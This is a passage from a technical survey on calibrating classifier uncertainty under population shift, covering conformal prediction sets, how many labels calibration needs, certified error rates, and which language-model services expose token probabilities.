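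North could include "malignant" whenever its probability is at least 0.30, which covers 90 of its 100 malignant scans. South has 200 malignant scans and must cover 180 of them. Even if its sets cover all 100 ordinary malignant scans, they must also include "malignant" for at least 80 of the textured ones. A rule that uses no new labels has the same scans and the same old labels as inputs at both hospitals, so it produces the same sets at both. If it covers 180 malignant scans at South, it also needlessly includes "malignant" for at least 80 healthy patients at North.

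In general, the needless labels per case come to at least

β = m(θ − α) / θ

where m is the share of unfamiliar inputs (0.1 here), θ is the share of the class that would lie among them in the worse population (0.5), and α is the accepted miss rate (0.1). That gives 0.08 per scan, or 80 in 1,000. A rule with one cut-off for "malignant" would do worse, because it would have to lower the cut-off from 0.30 to 0.02 and would add "malignant" to many ordinary scans as well. Collecting another million unlabelled scans wouldn't help either hospital.

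The problem remains even if a method only has to guarantee overall coverage. Doula (2026) proves in *Conformal Calibration Transfer* that a rule that guarantees 90% coverage without labels from the new population must, in the worst case, return sets that contain on average at least 90% of the classes. If the new labels were completely random, a set with nine of ten classes would contain the true class 90% of the time, and a smaller set would do so less often. The unlabelled inputs can't rule this out.

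Both results allow any relation between the old and new populations. The difficulty disappears if a radiologist recognises the texture as an artefact and can therefore rule out South.

### What the new labels cost

When nobody can rule out such possibilities, Han and colleagues recommend labelling some new cases and setting a separate threshold for each class. Each class then needs at least

m ≥ ln(δ / 2K) / ln(1 − α)

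labelled cases before it can have a finite threshold. K is the number of classes, 1 − α is the coverage, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails for any of the classes. With 90% coverage, 90% confidence and ten classes, this is ln(0.005) / ln(0.9) = 50.3, so the hospital needs 51 labels per class. With 60 classes it needs 68 per class, or 4,080 in all.

The formula comes from setting the threshold at the largest nonconformity score among the m cases, which is the most cautious finite choice. That threshold is too low only if all m scores come from the lower 90% of the class's scores, which has a probability of 0.9^m. With ten classes, each gets a tenth of the total failure probability, and the method reserves half of that share to keep thresholds from being much too high. A hospital that cared only about coverage could use the reserved half too, and by the same argument would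 need 44 labels per class. With fewer labels, the threshold is infinite and the class appears in every set.

Rare classes further increase the number of patients a hospital must label, because it usually doesn't know which patients have a disease until it has labelled them. If 1% of patients have the disease, finding 51 cases means labelling about 5,100 patients. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes, with the most common class ten times as common as the rarest. They drew enough random cases to give every class its minimum of 91 if the cases had been spread evenly across classes. On average, 59% of the classes still had infinite thresholds.

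Prediction sets can still be large when there are enough labels for finite thresholds. In a test with 60 classes and 95% confidence, thresholds became finite at 74 labels per class. With 79 labels per class, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class-by-class calibration on the same labels, and with 149 they were 2.25 times as large. Ordinary calibration can produce a finite 90% threshold from nine labels per class, but its guarantee holds only on average.

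### Old labels on real shifts

The proof concerns the worst case, so Han and colleagues also tested how old labels perform under actual population changes. They calibrated for 90% coverage, with either one threshold shared by all classes or a separate threshold for each. The table shows coverage in the new population, overall and averaged over the tenth of classes with the lowest coverage.

| Change of population | Classes | Overall, shared threshold | Weakest tenth, shared threshold | Weakest tenth, separate thresholds | Average set size, shared threshold | Average set size, separate thresholds |
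|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions, new people | 60 | 88.1% | 73.5% | 81.0% | 3.85 | 4.74 |
| Recorded actions, different sensor | 5 | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100), added noise | 100 | 83.8% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 2.56 | 3.61 |
| Clip art to photographs (Office-Home) | 65 | 98.1% | 81.5% | 89.3% | 1.56 | 3.31 |
| Sketches to photographs (DomainNet) | 345 | 97.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 4.88 | 13.93 |

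In the clip-art test, overall coverage was 98%, but coverage for one class was only 19%. Separate thresholds raised the lowest coverage to 86%. On sketches, they made the weakest tenth worse and nearly tripled the size of the sets, and with the different sensor they had almost no effect. Nobody could have predicted which of these outcomes to expect from the old thresholds alone.

New labels were better than old ones only when there were enough of them. For the recordings of new people, calibrating on about 334 old labels per class gave the weakest tenth 79.3% coverage in one split of the data. Calibrating on 19 new labels per class gave 75.7%, with sets that were 50% larger. The new labels did better than the old ones starting at about 42 per class, or roughly 2,500 in total. Someone with a small labeling budget may well do better with a large stock of old labels, although they would be relying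 on the shift being mild.

### When only the inputs or only the proportions change

One way to rule out the awkward possibilities is to assume covariate shift. The mix of inputs changes, but the same input still has the same chance of each outcome. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a correction for this case, which weights each calibration score by

w(x) = density of x in the new population / density of x in the old one

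Suppose that eight of the ten calibration scans from the previous section came from patients under 60 and two, with scores of 0.41 and 0.72, came from older patients. If half of the new patients are over 60, each scan from an older patient gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and each scan from a younger patient gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The threshold for 80% coverage rises from 0.55 to 0.72 because the older patients' scores count for more.

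*KMM-CP* (2026) points out that the guarantee is exact only when the weights are known, but in practice people usually estimate them from unlabelled inputs. The two populations must also overlap, since no weighting could make up for a calibration set without any older patients. Both problems can be partly detected without new labels. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is the number of equally weighted cases that the weighted ones are equivalent to. In the example it is 6.4 out of ten, and a much smaller value would mean that the threshold depends on only a handful of scans.

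Weighting for covariate shift assumes that the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both populations, which nobody can check without outcomes from the new one. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, reports 84.7% coverage on a second group of patients against a 95% target, and weighting did not change that figure. The relation between inputs and labels had probably changed as well, or the estimated weights were poor.

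Label shift is the opposite assumption, that the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before, as when a disease becomes rarer without changing its appearance on scans. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also handles it with weights, which here compare how common each class is in the two populations. Class-by-class coverage needs no weights, because the old threshold for each class stays valid. In simulations of pure label shift by Han and colleagues, the old class-by-class thresholds kept coverage for the worst class at about 89%, close to the 90% target. Weights designed for covariate shift lowered it to between 80% and 87%, so correcting for the wrong kind of shift can be worse than not correcting at all.

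*The dashboard says “perfect”* (Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues, 2026) tested label shift on network traffic recorded in 2017 and 2018, using classifiers that detect six kinds of attack. A standard algorithm estimated the new class proportions from the classifiers' outputs, assuming that each class looked the same as before. That assumption failed because the attackers had switched tools, which changed how the attacks looked. The algorithm estimated that 75% to 79% of the 2018 traffic was harmless, but the true figure was 28.5%. It also estimated almost no traffic from three attack types that each made up 14.2%. Prediction sets built class by class to contain the correct class 90% of the time did so in between 14.5% and 38% of cases with the basic classifier, and in as few as 1.6% with another.

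Using this estimate to test the assumption requires knowing the true class proportions, although Ahmed and colleagues describe the test as free. A hospital might get those proportions from a disease registry without labelling its own scans. Even if the estimate matched them, that would be only weak evidence for the assumption, because a class can change its appearance while remaining just as common.

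### Calibrating without true labels

If calibration labels are missing, the simplest substitute is the classifier's own predictions. Flechsig and Pilz (2025), in *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data*, prove that this gives coverage of at least 1 − α − β, where β is the classifier's error rate. In their example, a classifier predicts people's sex and weight category from their height and weight. It was 88.7% accurate, so with α = 0.05 the guaranteed coverage was 83.7%. The prediction sets covered 86.8% of people, compared with 95.1% with true calibration labels.

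This guarantee is weaker than the coverage from simply returning the classifier's top answer, which contains the truth at a rate of 1 − β rather than 1 − α − β. In the example, a class needed a probability of at least 0.575 to be included, so each set contained either the top answer or nothing. The cut-off is this strict because the classifier's chosen class always has the highest probability, which makes its answers look more reliable than they are. The method also assumes that the calibration cases come from the same population as the new ones, and that β is known for that population. An accuracy of 88.7% at the old hospital doesn't establish either assumption, and checking the accuracy at the new hospital requires labels.

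Mazuelas (2025), in *Split Conformal Classification with Unsupervised Calibration*, gets much better results by reusing the labelled training data. Each unlabelled calibration case receives a weight for every possible label. The method chooses weights that make the weighted cases nearly indistinguishable from the training data in a statistical test. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, average coverage was between 89% and 91% on eight of nine datasets and 85% on the ninth, which has 26 classes. Using the classifier's answers directly gave coverage between 62% and 88%.

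With this method, a hospital doesn't have to set aside labelled cases for calibration, but the method doesn't correct for a change of population. Mazuelas assumes that the training, calibration and new cases all come from one distribution, and the method works by making the unlabelled cases look like the training data. If the populations differed, the method would tend to hide the difference.

A hospital can test part of the assumption of a single population by comparing inputs. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* compared the distributions of two sets of lymphoma samples without using labels and detected a shift (p = 0.017). The old calibration was still of some use after the shift, since the prediction sets flagged 112 of the classifier's 129 errors as uncertain. A test on inputs can reject the assumption but cannot confirm it, because North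 and South would pass the test despite being different populations.

Other methods allow the populations to differ but assume a limit on how much. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) derives a lower bound on coverage from the classifier's loss on the old data and a limit on how far the features of each class have moved. In the paper's image tests, the method reduced the loss of coverage but returned larger prediction sets. The limit has to come from outside knowledge or a labelled sample, because unlabelled cases aren't enough to tell which class has moved.

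A hospital that replaces a scanner has a better option if it scans some patients on both machines. Doula's method uses these unlabelled pairs to learn how to convert old scans into the style of the new machine. It then converts the labelled old scans and calibrates on them, using their original labels. It also compares the classifier's confidence on converted scans and real new ones. If the new scans look up to 3 percentage points harder, including a margin for sampling error, the method aims for 93% coverage instead of 90%.

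Calibration on converted images alone left coverage more than one percentage point below target in 11 of 328 test settings. The adjustment restored coverage in all 11, but made the prediction sets about 1.8 times as large. It assumes that the difference in confidence is at least roughly as large as the hidden difference in nonconformity scores. Doula checked this on image benchmarks using true labels, and found that the difference in confidence was at most 4.4 percentage points smaller than the hidden one. A user would need some new labels to repeat the check.

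### Estimating accuracy for a whole batch

Some users only want to know whether the model still works and don't need prediction sets. A common method, average thresholded confidence, starts with labelled old cases. If the classifier was right on 90% of them, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of them exceed, say 0.62. If 82% of the new cases exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 82%. This works if the relation between confidence and accuracy is the same in the new population.

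*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with 11 others that use only the classifier's outputs on the new cases. The nuclear norm performed best. It is the sum of the singular values of a table with one row of class probabilities per case, scaled to be at most 1, and it is high when predictions are both confident and spread over the classes. For four cases and two classes, it is 1 if the classifier is certain and splits the cases evenly, 0.71 if it is certain that all four belong to one class, and 0.5 if it gives both classes equal probability in every case.

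Across image datasets with many kinds of shift, the nuclear norm explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on average, compared with 89% for thresholded confidence. The difference was larger in a ranking of 45 models on tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital, where the rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.77 for the nuclear norm and 0.11 for thresholded confidence.

Deng and colleagues fitted a line to artificially damaged copies of labelled images to convert a nuclear norm into an accuracy estimate. The estimate is therefore good only if the real shift falls on the same line. It also became unreliable when the rarest class had less than 0.4 times as many examples as the most common one, and classes are far less balanced than that in a hospital where 5% of scans are malignant. Users can check the class balance if they know roughly how common each class is, but they need labels from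 at least one real shift to check the line.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) assumes more explicitly that the shift involves only a few features together with the outcome. Its method finds the distribution that is closest to the old data while matching selected statistics of the new inputs. Its error estimates were 30% to 70% better than those of earlier methods on several shifts. The paper also states that the problem has no well-defined answer if the new population can differ arbitrarily from the old one.

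The network-traffic study shows how badly an estimate can fail when its assumption is wrong. One classifier labelled all traffic harmless, so it detected no attacks. Thresholded confidence estimated its accuracy at 100%, but the true figure was 28.5% in one direction of transfer and 44.9% in the other. The classifier's confidence was extremely high on every case, so every case exceeded the threshold. Ahmed and colleagues also used the method to choose among several models in 12 trials. It never selected the best one, and in six trials it selected one that detected no attacks. The nuclear norm should penalise a model that puts everything in one class, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't test it. It would also penalise a good model in a month with hardly any attacks.

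They recommend monitoring how often the conformal sets contain no class or more than one, which gave the right warning in all 12 trials. The kidney study suggests that this warning can also fail. For logistic regression, the share of such sets fell from 6.6% in India to zero in Boston, even though coverage fell to 24%. For another of the five classifiers, the share fell from 8.2% to 6.2%.

A few new labels would have been enough to detect that failure. If the sets have 90% coverage, the chance that they contain the correct label for five or fewer of ten random patients is about 1 in 600. If coverage is 24%, the chance is about 98%. Reliably detecting a fall to 84%, as with the skin lesions, would take roughly 200 labels. Checking an assumption can therefore take far fewer labels than the 4,080 needed to avoid making one for 60 classes. However, a check of overall coverage would still miss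 a rare class that the sets almost never include.

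## How many labelled examples calibration takes

Even when the labelled cases come from the right population, a small calibration set can give misleading results. The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, but the hospital draws only one. More labels make it likelier that this one set gives coverage close to the target. (Extra labels can also improve the failure score itself, as they did for PAGER.)

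### How far one calibration set can miss

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues derive the spread of coverage in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025). Imagine replacing each calibration score with the share of the whole population that scores lower. For independent cases without tied scores, these shares behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, so coverage is the k-th smallest of n such numbers, which has a Beta distribution:

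coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

With ten scans and α = 0.1, k is 10, so coverage is the largest of ten random numbers. It falls below 80% only if all ten do, which has probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The standard deviation of coverage is roughly √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)), so halving the spread takes about four times as many labels. The table gives results for a 90% target.

| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage (percentage points) | Chance that coverage is below 85% | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets exceed |
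|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 20% | 74.1% |
| 50 | 4.1 | 11% | 82.6% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 5.5% | 84.8% |
| 200 | 2.1 | 1.5% | 86.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | almost 0 | 88.4% |

Results on real images closely match the theory. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise nine types of tissue in colon images, then calibrated it many times on different small sets. With ten images per set, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. They argue that the usual guarantee suits a hospital that recalibrates on fresh cases before each round of use, but they consider such frequent recalibration infeasible in clinical practice.

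A few hundred labels therefore seem a sensible minimum for a hospital that calibrates once and wants overall coverage near 90%. Each group with a separate threshold needs a few hundred labels of its own.

### Asking for a minimum coverage

A hospital with few labels can instead choose a minimum coverage and how confident it wants to be of reaching it. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues use the Beta distribution to find the lowest threshold that meets both requirements. With 100 cases, the usual threshold for 90% coverage is the 91st smallest score. To be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90%, the hospital needs the 96th. This raises average coverage to about 95% and, if a regression model's errors follow a bell curve, widens its intervals by about a fifth. With 1,000 cases, the same requirement raises average coverage only to about 91.5%.

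With fewer labelled cases, this correction gives the hospital larger prediction sets, and below 29 cases even the largest score isn't a high enough threshold. The 51 labels per class in the previous section come from similar reasoning. The sets grow much less if the hospital accepts a lower minimum coverage. With 100 cases, it can have 95% confidence in at least 85% coverage by using the 92nd smallest score as the threshold, only one place above the usual one.

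### Certifying an error rate

Hospitals may care more about the error rate among the predictions they accept without review. *ShiftGuard* measures how many labels it takes to certify such a rate, using a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images with 92.9% accuracy. It compares five scores: maximum softmax probability, entropy, the distance from an image's features to the centre of the predicted class, a combination of the first two, and a combination of all three. The combinations are logistic regressions fitted to a separate set of 1,000 labelled images.

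For each candidate threshold, the method counts the accepted calibration images and the errors among them. It then computes an upper bound on the true error rate, and certifies the threshold if the bound is no higher than the target. If m accepted images contain no errors, the bound is

U = 1 − δ^(1/m)

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. For a single threshold chosen in advance, with δ = 0.05, a 5% target requires 59 accepted images without an error. But the study considers five scores, 21 thresholds for each and three calibration sizes, or 315 combinations. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, it divides δ by 315, and the minimum rises to 171.

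The table shows the percentage of 10,000 test images that each score could accept under a certified threshold. A dash means no threshold qualified.

| Score | 5% target, 250 labels | 5%, 500 | 5%, 1,000 | 10% target, 250 labels | 10%, 500 | 10%, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 70.8 | 80.4 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Entropy | 70.8 | 80.6 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
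| Distance | – | – | 62.0 | 71.8 | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| Softmax and entropy | 70.8 | 80.6 | 84.8 | 88.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| All three | – | 67.7 | 80.6 | 88.3 | 93.8 | 93.8 |

The 10% target is easy to meet because the network is wrong on only 7.1% of the test images even if it accepts them all. At the 5% target, certifying a threshold required at least 171 accepted images with no errors, or at least 220 with one. With 250 labels, entropy met this requirement with 178 accepted images and no errors, but the combination of all three signals did not meet it at any threshold. The combination failed because adding distance had moved some mistakes into the most trusted part of the ranking. The 5,000 most trusted test images included 8 errors when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by the combination.

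Entropy's certificate with 250 labels was also partly luck. The certified threshold had an error rate of 0.65% on the test images, and at that rate a sample of 178 accepted images would be error-free only about 31% of the time. For the three-signal combination, accepting 70% of images gives an error rate of about 1.6%, and the chance of an error-free calibration is about 6%. Another draw of 250 images might well have left all five scores without a certificate. The study used one network and one set of calibration images, and it took the smaller sets from the largest, so the exact percentages matter less than the general pattern.

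Certified thresholds are very cautious. With 1,000 labels and a target error rate of 5%, the images accepted using entropy had an actual error rate of 2.05%. A hospital could make the thresholds less cautious by considering fewer options. If it considered one score, 21 thresholds and one calibration size, the minimum number of error-free images needed to certify a threshold would fall from 171 to 118.

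### Separate labels for separate jobs

ShiftGuard's 1,000 calibration labels were only part of its labelled data. It used 45,000 images to train the network, 2,000 to decide which stage of training to keep, 1,000 to find the class centres, and 1,000 to fit the combinations and set the candidate thresholds. The 10,000 test images were separate from all of these.

A hospital with 500 labelled scans cannot reliably use all of them for both training and calibration. The network scores better on scans it was trained on than on new ones, so calibrating on those scans sets the threshold too low, and the prediction sets miss the correct label too often. Training errors mislead a second model for the same reason.

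Choosing between methods causes a similar problem. Suppose 20 acceptance rules each have a true error rate of 5%, which is just too high for the hospital. Each rule has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 59 accepted calibration scans. If their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one rule makes no errors by luck. If that happens, a hospital that picks the rule with the fewest errors will pick one that made none by luck.

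One solution is to choose the score or predictor with one set of labels and calibrate with another. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) does this to select a nonconformity score, and coverage stays exactly at the target level. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) allows a different predictor for each new case, as long as the rule for choosing doesn't depend on the calibration data. Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data between training and calibration, but it requires retraining the model for every candidate answer (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

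Reusing labels sometimes does little harm. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), which sets thresholds for classes without calibration data, originally used the same cases to fit its adjustment and to set its final threshold. Holding back a quarter of the cases to set the threshold raised coverage from 89.94% to 90.11%, against a target of 90%. The researchers had expected the adjustment to be worse with fewer cases, but found no measurable loss over ten splits. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) compared reusing all 1,200 calibration cases at every stage of a three-stage selection problem with using a separate 400 at each. Reuse had no guarantee, but it didn't visibly fail. Both methods reuse data in a limited way, so these results only weakly support calibrating a large network on its training cases.

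The best division between training and calibration depends on how hard the task is to learn. Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, looked for the division that gives the shortest prediction intervals. In linear regression with d features, a noise variance of 1 and normally distributed inputs, imperfect training adds

d / (n₁ − d − 1)

to the expected squared error, where n₁ is the number of training cases. With five features and 200 labelled cases, training on 100 adds 0.053 and training on 150 adds 0.035. But moving those 50 cases out of the calibration set raises the standard deviation of coverage from 3.0 to 4.1 percentage points.

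In simulations of linear regression with 100 to 2,000 cases, splitting the data roughly equally between training and calibration gave the shortest intervals. More flexible models need a larger share for training. For a method that predicts by averaging nearby cases, in theory the training set should grow with the square of the calibration set when there are four features, so doubling the calibration set would require four times as many training cases. A hospital that buys a finished classifier avoids this trade-off and can use all its labels to choose and calibrate a score.

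### When the outcome is rare

A data set can also have enough labels in total but too few examples of the outcome that matters. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict whether a lung-cancer patient will die within two years. If the prediction set contains only "survives", the system releases the patient without review, and a doctor reviews everyone else. The models came from one collection of patients, and the researchers tested them on 123 patients from another, 28 of whom had died.

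The 123 patients were repeatedly divided into three groups: 31 to adjust the predictions for the lower death rate, 31 to calibrate and 61 to test. With one threshold for both outcomes, a model based on clinical records sent only 42.5% of patients to review and had an overall coverage of 91%, but 39% of the patients who died were not sent to review. An overall guarantee of 90% allows this because, when 22.8% of patients die, the prediction sets can miss up to 44% of the deaths and still reach 90% coverage if they are right about every survivor.

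A separate threshold for deaths would protect these patients, but it requires at least nine deaths in the calibration group. With fewer, every prediction set includes "dies" and the system can't release anyone. The table shows the results of using separate thresholds as the calibration group grew and the test group shrank.

| Calibration patients | Average number of deaths | Chance of fewer than nine deaths | Test patients sent to review | Patients left for testing |
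|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.6 | 99% | 99.7% | 72 |
| 31 | 7.1 | 77% | 95% | 61 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 40% | 89% | 52 |
| 51 | 11.6 | 9% | 85% | 41 |
| 61 | 13.9 | 1% | 85% | 31 |

Labelling more survivors would not help. A hospital with the same death rate would need to calibrate on 55 new patients to have a 90% chance of including nine deaths.

The shortage of deaths, which Li and colleagues blame for the high review rate, is probably only part of the explanation. With 61 calibration patients there were nearly always enough deaths for a finite threshold, yet the system still sent 85% of patients to review. Until the calibration group contains 19 deaths, the threshold depends entirely on the death to which the model assigned the lowest probability, so one such case can send almost everyone to a doctor. A model that ranked patients better would assign very low probabilities to fewer of the patients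 who died.

### Making a few labels go further

Hospitals usually have many more unlabelled scans than labelled ones. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents SemiCP, a method that uses both. SemiCP first computes each unlabelled image's nonconformity score as if the classifier's top answer were right. These scores tend to be too low because some top answers are wrong. To correct each one, SemiCP finds the labelled image with the most similar top-answer score and adds the difference between that image's true-label score and its top-answer score.

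For example, if an unlabelled image has a top probability of 0.80, its provisional score is 0.20. The closest labelled image has a provisional score of 0.21, but the classifier was wrong about it and its true score is 0.85. The method adds the difference, 0.64, to the unlabelled image's provisional score, which gives an estimated score of 0.84. It then calibrates on the true and estimated scores together.

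One test on CIFAR-10 used a score that adds up the probabilities of the true class and every class ranked above it. With ten labelled images, coverage missed the target by an average of 6.59 percentage points. Adding 4,000 unlabelled images reduced this gap to 1.23 points, while adding 90 labelled images instead reduced it only to 2.37.

The savings depend heavily on the nonconformity score. With 80 labels and a score of 1 minus the probability of the true class, SemiCP cut the average gap from 2.64 to 0.88 points on CIFAR-10. The gap fell only from 2.68 to 2.57 on CIFAR-100 and from 2.69 to 2.63 on ImageNet. The method can do worse than ordinary calibration when the classifier is inaccurate. It guarantees the target coverage only up to an error in the estimated scores, and a hospital would need more labels to measure that error.

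Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, keep a full guarantee even if the guessed labels are wrong. Their estimate of the error rate is

average error on unlabelled cases, using guessed labels + average of (true error − error using guessed labels) on labelled cases

The second part corrects the bias in the first. Good guesses reduce the number of labels needed because they make the second part's variance smaller. Suppose prediction sets miss the truth 10% of the time. With 100 labels alone, the estimated miss rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Adding 10,000 unlabelled cases reduces this to about 2 points if true and guessed labels disagree about whether the set missed in only 4% of cases, equally often in each direction. Labels alone would achieve the same precision with about 220 examples. If the disagreement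 rate is 9% or more, the unlabelled cases don't reduce the number of labels needed.

The guesses should come from a different and preferably better model. A classifier's top answer is nearly always in its own prediction set, so if it were used as the guessed label, the sets would seem almost never to miss. The second part of the estimate would then have to account for nearly all the misses, and the estimate would be no more precise than one made from the labels alone.

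### What the labels cost

How long a label takes to get depends on how the truth becomes known. In the lung-cancer study, each label took two years, and spending more money would not have shortened the wait. A radiologist, however, can label a scan straight away. At an assumed two minutes per scan, 250 labels would take about 8 hours and 1,000 about 33.

The hospital can recover those hours if a larger calibration set means fewer scans to review. With 1,000 labels instead of 250, entropy accepted 14 more images in every 100 at ShiftGuard's 5% target. If scans gave the same result, and labelling one took as long as reviewing it, the hospital would recover the time spent on the 750 extra labels after about 5,400 new scans. It would recover the time spent on the first 250 extra labels after about 2,600 scans, but would need about 11,700 to recover the time spent on the last 500.

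However, the network was wrong on 128 (about 9%) of the 1,398 test images that entropy accepted with 1,000 calibration labels but not with 250. The overall error rate stayed well below 5% because the network was rarely wrong on the other accepted images. A hospital that wanted to miss as few errors as possible might prefer to keep reviewing the additional images, even with a certificate that allows it to stop.

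## Which models each method supports and what it costs to run

Besides labels, most methods need some access to the model. A hospital that rents a model over the internet may see only its answers, while the company that trained it can inspect and change any part of the model.

### From final answers to control over training

| Access to the predictor | Methods it permits | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
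| Final answers only | Stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers, a second model trained on past mistakes | Every user |
| Class or token probabilities | Maximum softmax probability, margin, entropy | Users of most classifiers and some language-model services |
| Internal activations | Probes, distances between features | Anyone who runs the model on their own computers |
| Gradients | Gradient-based scores, brief fine-tuning | The same people, with more memory and computing |
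| Control over training | Ensembles, PAGER | The developer, or anyone with the training data and enough computing |

Each kind of access in the table usually includes the kinds above it. Data-SUITE needs no access to the model because it checks only the input records. Monte Carlo dropout needs access to the network's internals and a network trained with dropout. Split conformal calibration works with any of these scores, but full conformal prediction requires retraining the model.

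### Which services return token probabilities

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of OpenAI's interfaces, lists an option that returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their log probabilities. A log probability of −0.51 means a probability of 0.60.

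The option to return probabilities isn't available for OpenAI's most capable GPT-6 models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove it whenever a model reasons before answering. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can answer without reasoning, though perhaps less accurately, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot. Developers must also remove the temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are, when a model reasons, so users of Astra can't raise it to make repeated answers more varied.

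Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's models use Claude. The layer ignores requests for token probabilities without giving an error message, so a program that switches services could lose its confidence scores without anyone noticing. It also returns only one answer per request. Anthropic intends the layer mainly for testing, and these limits don't necessarily apply to Anthropic's own interface.

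Google appears to have stopped returning token probabilities for Gemini 3 models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced token probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. In a later forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that requests for them had stopped working that day, with an error message that the model didn't support them. Someone replying to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* wrote that Gemini 3 models no longer return the probabilities and that this was intended. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but it agrees with the error message.

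A hospital that builds its review system on token probabilities from a provider's service can lose access to them when the provider changes a setting or retires a model. Running an open model on its own computers avoids this risk.

Another option is to compute probabilities with a different model. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) takes answers from three models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, and scores the text with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. This method needs only the final answers, and reading an existing answer takes less computing than writing a new one. But the scoring models may lack information that the predictor has.

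### One answer or several

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the methods that need only a model's final answers into five kinds: those that ask the model for its confidence, compare repeated answers, examine its explanations, use several agents, or combine approaches.

Asking a model for its confidence takes at most one extra request, but the result depends on the wording (*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, 2026). Training on human feedback can make token probabilities less realistic, in which case stated confidence is sometimes closer to the model's true accuracy. But prompting alone doesn't consistently correct overconfidence (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026). Confidence that matches accuracy on average also may not rank correct answers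 above incorrect ones. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated on average but has an AUROC of 0.5.

Token probabilities have to become a single score for the whole answer. The simplest method multiplies them. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its sequence probability is 0.36. Longer answers tend to have lower products, so another common score, perplexity, corrects for length:

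perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(−1/n)

Here it is about 1.41, and higher values mean less confidence. The correction doesn't always help. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.796 for sequence probability and 0.752 for perplexity with Llama-3.1-8B.

P(True) gives the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "true" as the confidence score. It usually takes two requests, one for the answer and one for the check.

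Three studies from 2026 show how much the best method varies. *Why Don't You Know?* compared 16 methods. *The Origins of Stochasticity* tested a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, as it reasoned before answering. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* included GPT-4.1, which it tested on four sets of questions. The table adds two results from earlier sections, one from Fazla and colleagues' medical-image questions and one from Lugoloobi and colleagues' maths probe.

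| Model | Method | Model calls per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Probability of the chosen option | 1 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Agreement among answers | 10 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sequence probability | 1 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Semantic density | Several | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Sequence probability | 1 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Number of different meanings | Several | 0.81 |
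| GPT-4.1, average of four datasets | P(True) | 2 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1, average of four datasets | Semantic entropy | Several | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Activation probe, before the answer | Less than 1 | 0.84 |

The questions differ between models, so only methods tested on the same model are comparable. Sampling repeated answers helped a great deal with the two Llama models. With the other two, it did worse than scores that need less compute, perhaps because those models repeated their mistakes.

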